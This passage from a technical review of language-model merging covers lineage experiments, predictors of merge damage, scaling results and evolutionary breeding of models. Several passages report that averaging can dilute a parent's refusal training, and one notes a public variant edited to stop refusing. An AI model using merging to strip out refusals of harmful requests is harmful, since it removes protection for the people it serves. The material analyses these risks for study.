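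After training, some lineages merged. The program averaged two adapters in whichever of three proportions scored best on a small validation set, and the result became the next parent. Gilestro repeated the experiment with three seeds and different merging rules. Scores are mean accuracy over all six skills.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
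| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages that were required to merge scored about as well as those that never merged, but their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. They failed to learn the later skills, and their accuracy on skills they had already learned fell to 0.24. That accuracy stayed near 0.78 in lineages that never merged or could decline to.

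Lineages that could decline a merge learned faster at first, leading 0.68 to 0.60, but the lead disappeared. They refused 44 per cent of proposed merges at the start and all of them by the end. Refusals rose with the generation number regardless of the partner's skills, although Gilestro had expected lineages to refuse partners with little to offer. A fixed rule for when to stop merging did just as well. A single model taught all six skills reached 0.80, so in this setting merging sped up learning without raising the final score. Every lineage was going to receive every skill anyway, so merging had little to add. The experiment cannot show how much merging helps when a lineage has no other way to acquire an ability, as with the Japanese mathematics model, whose makers lacked some of its parents' training data.

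The reason for the collapse is still unclear. Two of the six skills had conflicting conventions for answering a two-way choice, with one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". In the original schedule, problems began at about the time lineages started merging with partners whose conventions clashed with their own. Gilestro then tried two other schedules, one in which every lineage learned the conflicting pair in the first two generations and one in which every lineage learned it in the last two. Compulsory merging collapsed both times, to 0.28 and 0.39. When the pair came last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the lineages had learned either skill.

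Conflicting conventions therefore cannot have started that collapse. Gilestro suggests that they affect how much damage each merge does, while something that grows with the generations determines when lineages stop recovering. This could be the adapter's age or the number of skills in it, which always rose together. Lineages that merged with an ancestor also finished well below those that never merged, even though they shared the ancestor's conventions, which also suggests a cause other than conventions.

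This result partly eases and partly supports the worry about long lineages. Repeated merging without selection ruined the models, so a long pedigree does not by itself make a model more capable. But testing each merge once, and rejecting it if it failed, prevented the damage, and an automated pipeline can easily run such a test.

The outcome then depends on what the test measures. In a separate simulation, Gilestro had 60 agents evolve for 80 generations and scored them either on their actual performance or on their agreement with one another. Agents scored on agreement settled on the same wrong answer. He acknowledges that this rule was bound to produce agreement, but an operator who lets models grade one another without an outside check would be using a similar rule.

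### When two lineages can no longer merge

Biologists call two populations reproductively isolated when they can no longer produce healthy, fertile offspring together. This can happen without a harmful mutation in either population. Each accumulates changes that work well on their own, but a change from one may be incompatible with a change from the other. With k changes in total, k(k − 1) / 2 pairs might be incompatible, so 10 changes give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. Isolation should therefore develop faster and faster as the populations diverge.

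If models worked like this, two variants trained separately for long enough would become impossible to merge. Gilestro first looked for the effect in small image classifiers. He made pairs of copies of a trained network and trained each copy on classes the other lacked, but the pairs could still be merged after up to 6.4 times the original amount of training. Each copy had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50 on the full set, while the network made by averaging the two scored 0.955.

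Conflicting labels had the opposite effect. He trained pairs of networks on the same images but swapped the labels of some classes for one network in each pair. As the share of swapped classes rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Putting the hidden units into matching order reduced the barrier between two networks with the same labels from 0.04 to 0.001, but with conflicting labels it reduced the barrier only from 0.502 to 0.497.

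Some of this damage follows from logic. If one parent labels an image a 3 and the other labels it an 8, a single network's label must differ from at least one of theirs. No method of averaging can fix that, but routing can, given information about which parent's convention the user wants.

Language models showed the same contrast. Gilestro trained two specialists to sort lists without being told the direction, one in ascending order and the other in descending order. When their training fully conflicted, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three seeds, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25. Specialists trained on unrelated tasks merged without harm, and increasing their training from 1 pass through the data to 12 raised the merged model's score from 0.76 to 0.95.

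*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training does harm merges. The researchers fine-tuned seven copies of T5-Base, each on a different language task, and merged them at different stages of training. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the parent models improved by 3.7 points on average, but merges made by task arithmetic got worse by the same amount. Late in training, the parents were mostly memorising a few difficult examples. The researchers argue that this produced peculiar changes to the weights, which interfered with one another when the models were merged.

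The effect of overtraining also depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) combined five Qwen 3.5 specialists with up to 4 billion weights each. Training the specialists for five times the ideal length lowered the score of plain averaging by 14 to 23 points. TIES did best with overtrained parents, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did at the ideal length. Horoi and colleagues had found that TIES was among the methods that overtraining hurt most.

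The number of parents may explain part of the disagreement. Gilestro merged two at a time, and dilution gets worse with five or seven. A program generated his puzzles, which probably contained few oddities to memorise. Some of the specialists may also have been undertrained after one pass. His experiments show that models can remain compatible after long separate training, but not that such training is generally harmless.

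### Predicting the damage from the parents' answers

If conflict between the parents' answers causes the damage, comparing their answers to the same questions should help predict it. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of specialists, made under 13 training conditions with three seeds each. Depending on the condition, he taught the parents contradictory conventions, gave them the same questions with compatible answers, or trained them for longer on unrelated tasks. For each pair he measured the merge penalty, the accuracy lost by using the merged model instead of sending each question to the right parent.

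The share of questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the penalty, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked the pairs exactly by damage and 0 would mean that it was no help. When Gilestro left out each condition in turn and predicted it from the others, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.40. This is high enough to be useful for screening, but the prediction will be wrong for many individual pairs. Counting only confident disagreements, which he had expected to work better, gave a correlation of 0.46.

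The similarity of the parents' weight changes barely predicted the penalty, although it had looked like the best measure at first. Its correlation with the penalty was 0.60 in an early version of the test, which left out the pairs that shared questions and agreed on the answers. Adding those pairs reduced the correlation to 0.03. Parents that train on the same questions end up with similar weight changes, so the measure had been detecting shared training data. With only 39 pairs, however, the differences between individual measures were not statistically significant.

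Larger studies also support comparing how the parents process the same inputs. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged specialists eight at a time in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. The performance losses closely tracked differences in how the parents represented their tasks internally, but hardly tracked four measures of conflict between their weights. The merging method mattered less than the combination of tasks. On one language test with two possible answers, a 7-billion-weight Qwen specialist scored 78.9, but four of the five merging methods produced models that scored between 16.9 and 22.5. Guessing would score about 50, so these merged models were systematically choosing the wrong answer. A conflict over which label means "yes" would produce that pattern.

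*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 possible warning signs that two models will merge badly, using 190 pairs of image classifiers. The most consistent was a difference between the parent models' gradients, the directions in which further training would push them. But the best predictors varied with the merging method, and some that predicted a good merge under one method predicted a bad one under another, so no single compatibility score for a pair of parents holds for every method.

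### Refusal as a possible convention

Gilestro did not test safeguards. His language models were small, most of his comparisons used three seeds, and the six-generation experiment used a single base model. Treating refusal and compliance as conflicting conventions is an inference from his results.

If one parent has learned to refuse a request and the other to answer it, a merged model cannot do both. Comparing the parents' weights would give little warning of the outcome, but putting the same harmful requests to both might. The comparison between refusal and answer labels has weaknesses, though. "Yes" and "1" are interchangeable labels that a specialist learns from a few hundred examples, whereas a developer may have trained refusal into the shared base, in which case both parents start with it. Conflicting conventions also often left Gilestro's merged models unable to do the task at all,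 and a conflict over refusal might similarly produce a muddled answer that neither refuses nor helps.

Averaging can also dilute a safeguard that only one parent has, even if no parent was trained against it. Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialist models, one trained to refuse harmful requests and the others trained on mathematics, code, following instructions and multilingual text. At 4 billion weights, plain averages of the five never refused more than 25.5 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, while merges made with the TIES method refused up to 68.5 per cent.

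In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) come closer to testing for a clash. They measured how far a merged model's next-word predictions departed from those expected by adding its parents' separate effects. On programming prompts, merging a coding specialist with a safety specialist caused about six percentage points more interference than merging it with a mathematics specialist. On mathematics prompts there was no difference. Such shifts in prediction do not necessarily change whether a model refuses a request. The wording around a prompt could also hide the interference. For one set of public programming prompts, the gap between the two merges was 6.9 points, but it shrank to 0.3 when they put the same prompts into the template used to train the specialists. Someone who tests a merged model only in that template could miss a change that users encounter in other formats.

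## Experiments on whether a merged model gains its parents' abilities

A merged model can gain its parents' abilities in at least three senses: it may match each parent on that parent's own task, beat every parent on average, or do something that no parent could do. For example, suppose one parent scores 80 on mathematics and 40 on medicine, and the other scores 40 and 80. A merged model that scores 70 on both has a higher average than either parent (70 versus 60), but it is worse than each parent at that parent's stronger subject.

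Unless a merged model has a new ability, it gives people little that they could not already get from its parents. Someone who has downloaded both specialists can send each question to the right one, and will usually get better answers than from a merge. The Japanese mathematics model of Akiba and colleagues comes close to having a new ability, because every question required two skills at once. Gilestro's merged specialists had a better average but no new ability, because each kind of puzzle could already be solved by one of the parents.

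Experiments need to compare a merged model with more than its parents. Fine-tuning often damages a model's general abilities, so a merged model may beat its parents only because merging undid some of that damage. A comparison with the parents' shared base model would reveal this. A comparison with a single model trained on all the parents' data shows how much performance is lost by merging instead.

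### Parents that nobody chose to go together

In most merging experiments, researchers train the parents themselves, each for a different task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead used variants that others had already uploaded to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. They chose twelve variants of each of four base models. Two of the base models were from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, and they had 3 to 8 billion weights. The Llama 3.1 8B variants included models for Italian, Japanese, finance and drug treatment. The Llama 3.2 3B variants included one trained to refuse harmful requests and another edited to stop refusing them.

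Merging public variants is a harder test than merging models trained for clearly separate specialties, because two variants may have learned the same subject in different ways or learned opposite behaviors. Many of the variants were also poor models before merging. Only 12 of the 48 scored higher than their own base models on the average of sixteen benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of science, medicine, common sense and reasoning.

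For each base, the team drew fifteen random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten parents, and merged each set with every method. They also merged all twelve parents once. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tried four newer methods:

- Model Stock moves from the base towards the average of the parents, and stops sooner if the parents' changes point in different directions.
- TSV-Merge breaks each layer's changes into patterns of different strengths, keeps each parent's strongest patterns and adjusts them so that they don't overlap.
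- Iso-C adds up the parents' changes and then gives all the patterns in the sum equal strength.
- Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weaker patterns, and works as an addition to task arithmetic or TIES.

Averaged over the four bases, the merges differed from the base model's score by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Method | 2 parents | 6 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
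| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains of any size, and even those were small, about one point on a base score of 55. Just under half of its merges beat the base with two parents, and all of them did with six or more.

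The winning method amounted to plain averaging, because Hitit and colleagues set λ to 1 and used MergeKit's default setting, which divides the sum of the task vectors by their number. They found that most of the parents' task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. If twelve such vectors have equal length, their average is 1/√12, or 29 per cent, as long as each one. Averaging therefore kept the merged model close to the base while taking a little from every parent.

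Model Stock stayed closer still. It goes a fraction t of the way from the base to the average:

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

Here n is the number of parents and θ is the typical angle between their task vectors. With twelve parents and a cos θ of 0.01, t is 0.11, so the merged model is nearly the same as the base model. TIES did worse as λ increased, and the team had to set λ to 0.1. They suspect that the trimming and sign vote in TIES remove the small and opposing changes that would otherwise cancel out.

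TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base and harmed performance. With all twelve parents, Iso-C lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly nine points. Iso-C also produced the largest gain on any single benchmark, 13 per cent on a test of physical reasoning, so a developer who reported only that test could make a harmful merge look excellent. The team published results for a range of λ values with task arithmetic and TIES, but not with TSV-Merge or Iso-C. A smaller λ might have prevented some of the damage.

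Hitit and colleagues also conclude that task arithmetic beat the best parent for three of the four bases, but their own figures cast doubt on this. They compared all the merges from each base with a single reference variant, supposedly the one with the highest average score. Yet nine of the twelve Qwen3-4B variants, eight of the Qwen3-8B variants and two variants of each Llama model scored higher than the reference for their base. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merges scored below even the reference, by 0.6 points when all twelve parents were merged. For the other three bases, the comparison doesn't show whether merging beat every parent.

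A side experiment suggests that separate subjects mix more easily. The team merged three medical variants of Qwen3 with three mathematical ones. With most methods, the six-parent merges did about as well on each subject as merges of only the three relevant parents. This fits Gilestro's finding that specialists in unrelated tasks merge without much harm. But the experiment compares merges only with each other, and they may score alike because both stay close to the base model and gain little from their parents.

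### Scores between the parents' and internals beyond them

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, used parents from a single developer, Alibaba. They used five methods to merge a general Qwen2.5 model, trained to follow instructions, with a Qwen2.5 mathematics model and, separately, with a Qwen2.5 coding model. Each parent had 7 billion weights.

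The merged models mostly scored between their two parents on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, but below both on hard mathematics problems. SLERP did best, followed closely by averaging. TIES, with or without DARE, did worst and often produced models that scored below both parents.

Sigrist and Waldis also tested the models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as a grammatical feature, from the numbers a model computes while processing it. Across more than 160 such tests, merged models often beat both parents on word structure and syntax, especially when one parent was the mathematics model. A model's rank on the probes correlated only weakly with its rank on the ordinary tests.

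A probe can detect information that a model never uses. These merged models seem to have contained more grammatical information than either parent but answered questions no better, so the probe results are weak evidence that they gained an ability. The results do suggest that averaging can preserve or even strengthen some of what the parents learned while damaging the steps that turn it into a correct answer.

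### How much of each specialist survives

It is easier to measure which abilities a merged model keeps when each parent specialises in one skill. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with eight base models: two Llama and two Gemma models, each in a plain version and a version already trained to follow instructions. From each base, the researchers made five specialists, in mathematics, coding, multilingual questions, following precise instructions and refusing harmful requests. They then merged each set of five with eight methods.

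To score a merge, they divided its result on each task by that of the relevant specialist and averaged the five ratios. A score of 100 means the merge did as well as the specialists on average. The table includes their best method overall, Localize-and-Stitch, which looks for the weights that matter most to each task and copies only the changes to those weights onto the base model.

| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch |
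|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 100.1 |

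Merged models usually kept most but not all of the specialists' performance. The choice of base model mattered more than the merging method. Simple averages of Llama 3.2 3B specialists scored 57.0 when the specialists were built on the version without instruction tuning and 94.4 when they were built on the instruction-tuned version.

These percentages overstate how much merging preserves, because they include what the base model could already do. If the base scores 60 on a task, the specialist 80 and the merged model 72, the merged model gets 90 per cent on this measure but has kept only 60 per cent of the specialist's gain over the base. An instruction-tuned base can probably do much of the specialists' work before anyone fine-tunes it further, which would explain part of its advantage.

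The average can also hide the loss of a single skill, which in these experiments could be refusing harmful requests. A merge that fully matched four specialists and performed half as well as the fifth would still score 90.

He and colleagues conclude that larger models merge better, but their results only partly support this. The instruction-tuned Llama with 3 billion weights kept more of its parents' abilities than the one with 8 billion under every merging method. The team also trained the larger models differently, fine-tuning them at five times the learning rate of the smaller ones and giving the larger mathematics specialists an extra round of reinforcement learning.

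They also trained models on all five kinds of data together. These models usually did better than the merges on the five tasks, particularly when the tasks did not conflict and the data were well balanced. But the merges kept more of the base model's other abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Training five specialists costs about as much as training one model on everything, so merging saves little unless the parents already exist.

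### Larger models and more parents

A team from Google and two universities had tested much larger models a year earlier. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) used Google's closed model PaLM-2 in four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned specialist models for eight kinds of language task, such as summarising and answering questions, and made 384 merges of two, four, six or eight parents.

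Merged models with 8 billion weights kept 66 per cent of the specialists' performance when they combined two parents trained from the plain base, but only 39 per cent when they combined eight. With parents trained from an instruction-tuned base, the share fell from 91 to 86 per cent. Larger models generally kept more, and the four merging methods gave nearly the same results on the largest instruction-tuned models.

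Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found that adding parents helps. They trained nine specialists, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and coding, from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They evaluated 10,866 merges by their loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that a simple formula fitted the average closely:

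average loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of parents and b is a small constant. The floor is the loss that merges would approach as more parents are added, and A sets how far above the floor the loss starts. As models get larger, the floor falls, and A falls or stays about the same.

The 1/k pattern follows from averaging. When k specialists' task vectors are averaged, the expected squared distance between the result and the mean of all the specialists' task vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Near a smooth minimum, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance, so the excess loss shrinks at the same rate. If b is zero, adding a second parent removes half of a single specialist's excess loss, while adding a tenth removes only a ninetieth of it. In the experiments, five parents gave 85 per cent of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave 90 per cent.

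The two teams' results look contradictory because the teams measured different things. Yadav and colleagues scored each merge on its own parents' tasks, so the percentages fell as each added parent gave the merge another task to retain. Wang and colleagues tested all the merges on the same fields and averaged over many choices of parents. A merge of two of the nine specialists has no specialist for the other seven fields, so adding more naturally raises the average, even though performance in each specialist's own field may still fall.

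Lower loss does not always mean better answers. When Wang and colleagues tested merged Llama models on ordinary benchmarks, scores rose quickly up to about three parents and then levelled off, even though the loss kept falling. Larger merges also had lower loss. Merges of all nine specialists averaged 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 at 32 billion. This does not prove that size helps merging, because larger models predict text better whether or not they are merged.

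### Abilities that no parent had

Combining harmless abilities in a merged model can be dangerous only if the model can use them together. Most of the experiments above test skills one at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether merged models can do this.

Yadav and colleagues also tested their PaLM-2 merges on four kinds of task that none of the specialist models had trained on, such as completing sentences and deciding which sense of a word fits. The merges usually beat the base model. At 64 billion weights, they improved on the plain base model by about 30 per cent, which the team attributes largely to that model's poor performance. With the larger instruction-tuned models, merges of more than six specialists also beat a single model trained on all eight of the specialists' kinds of task.

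That is good evidence that merging can help with unfamiliar tasks. It does not establish that the merged model gained a new ability, because the team did not report how the individual specialists did on those tasks, and one of them might have done as well as the merged model. The base model could also already do the tasks to some extent.

A more convincing test would use problems that require two skills at once and that each parent almost always fails, even after many attempts. The Japanese mathematics result is suggestive but does not meet that standard. The best parent already solved 30 per cent of the problems, so the merge made an existing ability more reliable. The researchers would also need to compare the merge with using the parents in turn. In the Japanese case, one model could translate the question, a second could solve it and the first could translate the answer back. If that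 worked as well as the merge, merging would have made the skills more convenient to combine but would not have made anything new possible.

### Long tasks and lucky merges

Most of these benchmarks consist of short, separate questions, but people increasingly use models as agents that work through many steps, where small differences in accuracy can have large effects. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from an error, finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, that falls to 13 per cent. Merging could cause such a one-point drop without anyone noticing it on an ordinary benchmark.

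Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates the effect. But a merged agent's performance then depends heavily on how well it detects and corrects errors, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. Incompatible formats for giving commands to other software could be a particular problem. If each parent learned a different one, the merged model might choose the right action and still fail to issue a valid command. Sakana AI's merged web-shopping agent shows that merging can work for tasks with several steps, but shopping on a test site is much simpler than a day of programming. The models in these experiments are also small by current standards, so the results may not apply to merges as large as DeepSeek-R1T Chimera.

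Published merges are often the best of many attempts, so their scores can overstate their ability. Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, but a leaderboard doesn't show the merges that their makers tried and discarded. Suppose someone makes 100 merges, each with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and tests each one on a different random set of 1,000 questions. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the highest score would typically be about 4 points too high. Similar models tend to get the same questions right, so testing all the merges on the same questions would usually reduce this error, but would not remove it.

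The controlled experiments mostly avoid the problem. Hitit and colleagues averaged over many sets of parents, as did Wang and colleagues, though Hitit's group chose some of their settings using the same benchmarks they reported. In a third study, He and colleagues tried up to 35 settings for a merge but chose among them using separate questions. However, averages can understate what merging can achieve, because they describe a typical merge, while people who publish merges are looking for an exceptional one. Someone who makes a hundred merges, keeps the best and confirms its score on fresh questions may well end up with a better model than these averages suggest.

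## Evolutionary searches that breed models over many generations

A program can make a hundred merges and keep the best one without anybody comparing them by hand. In an evolutionary search it does this repeatedly, in a loop:

1. Make a batch of merged models that differ in their proportions or their parents.
2. Run each model on a fixed set of questions and give it a score.
3. Keep the highest scorers and discard the rest.
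4. Vary or combine the survivors to make a new batch, and go back to step 2.

Whoever runs the search chooses the scoring rule, called the fitness function. Crisostomi explains that users of Mergenetic, an open-source library for such searches, specify a merging method and a fitness function, then pick settings for an evolutionary algorithm. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) reports competitive results on modest hardware.

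*MERGE3* reduces the compute needed for scoring by testing each candidate on fewer questions and estimating its accuracy on the rest. The estimate assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted mixture of its parents' abilities, so it might miss an ability or a fault that neither parent had.

Some searches vary only the merging recipe. They make every candidate directly from the same original models, so even after a thousand trials the winner is one merge away from them. Other searches use the winners of each round as parents for the next, so the lineage gets longer with each round.

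### Searching for a recipe

Akiba and colleagues found their Japanese mathematics model by searching over recipes for merging three parent models. For each parent, a recipe specified how much of its task vector to add and how many of that vector's entries to keep, making six numbers in all. An algorithm called CMA-ES drew a small batch of recipes around a starting guess, scored the resulting models and moved its next batch towards the better ones. It also adjusted how widely it sampled and which numbers it changed together.

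The winning recipe gave the three parents similar weightings that added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the parents' changes instead of diluting them as a plain average would. It also kept more entries from the Japanese model than from the other two. Fine-tuning a single parent on the 1,069 problems used in the search reached 43.2 per cent at best, compared with 52 for the merge. The search was also fairly robust to irrelevant models. When the team added eight, including a German one and a biomedical one, a slightly modified search still reached 40.8 per cent, down from 50.

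A second search kept the weights fixed and looked for a good order in which to run the parents' layers. The team lined up the 64 layers of two models, repeated the sequence three times, and let the algorithm switch each of the 192 positions on or off, which allows 2¹⁹² arrangements. The algorithm also evolved multipliers for the numbers passing between layers, because a layer that has been moved may receive input on a scale it wasn't trained on. Over 100 rounds of 128 candidates, it found a stack of layers from one mathematics model and the Japanese model that scored 36.4 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the better parent.

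Akiba and colleagues examined where such gains came from in a pair of 13-billion-weight models. The search had dropped one layer of the mathematics model, and dropping that layer alone raised the model's score from 8 to 10 per cent. The complete stack scored 23.2 per cent. On some problems that only the stack got right, the mathematics model had reasoned correctly but in English, which the marking rule counted as wrong. Part of the measured gain therefore came from a change of language rather than better mathematics.

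These results are now mainly of historical interest. The team's best model scored 55.2 per cent, slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 (50.4) and well behind GPT-4 (78.8).

### Populations in which the offspring breed

Sakana AI published M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches) in 2025. The system keeps an archive of models, repeatedly merges two of them, and adds the child to the archive if it beats the worst model there. Children can become parents, so the merges build on one another.

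For each merge, the program picks a random split point in the list of weights and a random proportion. It mixes parents A and B in that proportion before the split and in the reverse proportion after it. If the proportion is 80 per cent, the child is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B before the split, and 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B after it. Later merges add more splits, so a descendant can have many segments with different mixtures, and nobody has to set the boundaries in advance.

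To stop the archive filling up with near-copies, M2N2 makes the models compete for credit. When answers are simply right or wrong, each question is worth one point, which all the models that solve it share:

fitness = sum over all questions of (this model's score / total score of all models in the archive)

In an archive of 15 models, each model gets 1/15 of a point for a question that they can all solve. A model that solves 100 such questions gets 6.7 points, while one that solves only ten questions that no other model can solve gets 10. The specialist therefore survives even though its accuracy is lower.

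Under the attraction rule, the program picks the first parent by fitness. It then looks for a partner that does well on questions the first parent gets wrong, giving the most weight to questions that few other models can answer.

In Sakana AI's trial with mathematics and web shopping, both parents were variants of Llama-2-7B. The scores are averages over three runs of each search:

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
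|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without movable split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| CMA-ES, one proportion per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The child's average was much better than either parent's, but it scored little more than half as much as the mathematics parent in mathematics, and routing would have done better on each task. Attraction made little difference here, and mattered less than the split points. Removing it lowered the score by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, although it did help in a test with small image classifiers.

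Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, a paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, follow biology more closely. Their search has four operations:

- Crossover merges two parents in proportion to their scores. If the parents score 60 and 40, the child is 60 per cent one and 40 per cent the other.
- Mutation adds small random numbers to some of the weights.
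- Selection keeps the top scorers and fills the remaining places by a draw that favours higher scores.
- Succession adjusts each model using directions of change taken from the best models so far, and steers it away from those of the worst.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues started with ten specialists fine-tuned from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. For each of twelve tests, they evolved a population for ten rounds, using 200 questions to measure fitness and up to a few thousand others for the final score. The largest gain over the best starting specialist was on DROP, a test of reasoning about passages of text, where the score rose 54.8 per cent, from 30.4 to 47.1.

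That figure comes from the full system, which has the three best models of the final population answer each question and then combines their answers. Without combining answers, the system scored 37.0 on DROP, so about 60 per cent of the gain came from running several models at once. On school mathematics, the best specialist scored 40.8, the system without combined answers 48.5, and the full system 51.2.

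Zhang and colleagues also removed the operations one at a time and found that selection mattered more than continued crossover. Choosing survivors at random lowered performance by an average of 14.7 per cent over three tests, whereas removing crossover lowered it by 3.7 per cent. The 3.7 per cent figure understates merging's contribution, because the starting population already consisted of random mixtures of the specialists. Leaving out that initial mixing lowered performance by 7.8 per cent.

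The improvement was greater in reasoning than in knowledge. On one set of difficult questions, the full system beat the best specialist by 24 per cent in subjects such as mathematics and physics, but by 6 per cent in subjects such as law and history. Recombination cannot supply a fact that none of the parents learned, so a knowledge gap they all share should be harder to remove than a trained refusal.

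A hobbyist could run a search of this size. The version without succession or combined answers took about 17 minutes to just over an hour on one consumer graphics card, depending on the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried populations of up to 40 models, and scores continued to rise.

### Running out of variety

Merging makes models more alike, so a population that starts with a few parents can run out of useful differences. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, measured this similarity as "model kinship", the correlation between two models' task vectors. Kinship is 1 if the vectors rise and fall together exactly, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

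The experiment started with three variants of Mistral-7B and in each generation used SLERP to merge the three best models in pairs. A second version also merged the best model with the one least related to it. The table gives the best new model of each generation, scored by its average on tests of common sense, school mathematics and truthfulness.

| Generation | Merging the best models | Adding a less related partner |
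|---|---|---|
| Original models | 66.28 | 66.28 |
| 1 | 66.84 | 66.84 |
| 2 | 68.72 | 68.72 |
| 3 | 68.59 | 69.06 |
| 4 | 68.53 | 69.03 |
| 5 | not run | 69.13 |

Merging only the best models stopped helping after the second generation, and by the fourth generation the parents in each pair had a kinship of at least 0.94. In the second version, a merge between parents with a kinship of 0.24 restored progress. Hu and colleagues compare the stalled lineage to inbreeding, but it resembles blending inheritance at least as closely, because averaging removes variation whether or not the parents are related.

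Merging less related partners scored only 0.4 points higher, in a single series of merges. The second version also ran for an extra generation, which gave it more chances to find a high score, and the same tests were used to choose parents and measure success. Merging all three original models in one step had already reached 68.05, so several generations of breeding added about a point.

Public merges show a similar slowdown. Hu and colleagues traced the ancestry of a highly ranked Mistral merge and found that five of the 14 merges along one line of descent improved the score by an average of just 0.57 points. Among the public merges they sampled, kinship predicted the size of a change in score better than whether it was an improvement. Merging distantly related models is therefore risky, and is useful only if someone tests the resulting models and discards the failures, as in Gilestro's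 six-generation experiment.

Random noise also adds variety that averaging alone cannot, because a weight that is 0.3 in every parent is also 0.3 in every average of them. The averages of two parents all lie on the straight line between them, and those of three parents lie within a triangle. The averages of ten parents span at most nine dimensions, in a space with one dimension for every weight.

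Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, use noise to leave that region. Their method, MERGEvolve, starts with a merged model and makes ten copies, adding a different small random number to every weight of every copy. It scores the copies on 200 questions and updates the model:

new weights = old weights + step size × sum of (rank value of each copy × noise added to that copy)

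The best copies have positive rank values and the worst have negative ones, so the update moves the model towards the noise that improved performance and away from the noise that reduced it. The weight that was 0.3 in every parent can now become 0.301. After ten such updates, the model almost certainly has weights that no average of the parents could produce.

The limit applies only to averages whose shares are positive and add up to one. TIES, task arithmetic at full size, and the amplified recipe that Akiba and colleagues found can all go beyond it without added noise.

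Wang and colleagues tested MERGEvolve on the same kind of specialists that Zhang and colleagues had used. It scored 37.0 on DROP and 15.5 on competition mathematics, while the best specialist scored 30.4 and 14.3. These gains depended on the merged starting point. When the search began with the best specialist instead, it finished at 29.8 and 12.9, slightly below that specialist's own scores. MERGEvolve had no clear advantage over breeding with mutation. The simpler version of Zhang and colleagues' search, in which a single model answers, scored higher on nine of the eleven tests that allow a comparison, though the two teams' runs may differ in other ways.

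To look for new abilities, Wang and colleagues gave the evolved model the questions that all ten specialists had failed. It answered 14 per cent of them correctly on a science test, 9.5 per cent on a general-knowledge test, 6.3 per cent on DROP and 2.3 per cent on competition mathematics. The first two figures are weak evidence, because those tests offer about four choices per question and guessing would score around 25 per cent. Answers to DROP and the mathematics problems are harder to guess, but a specialist that failed a problem once might solve it on another attempt, so even those results do not establish an ability that the parents lacked.

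### The Darwin models

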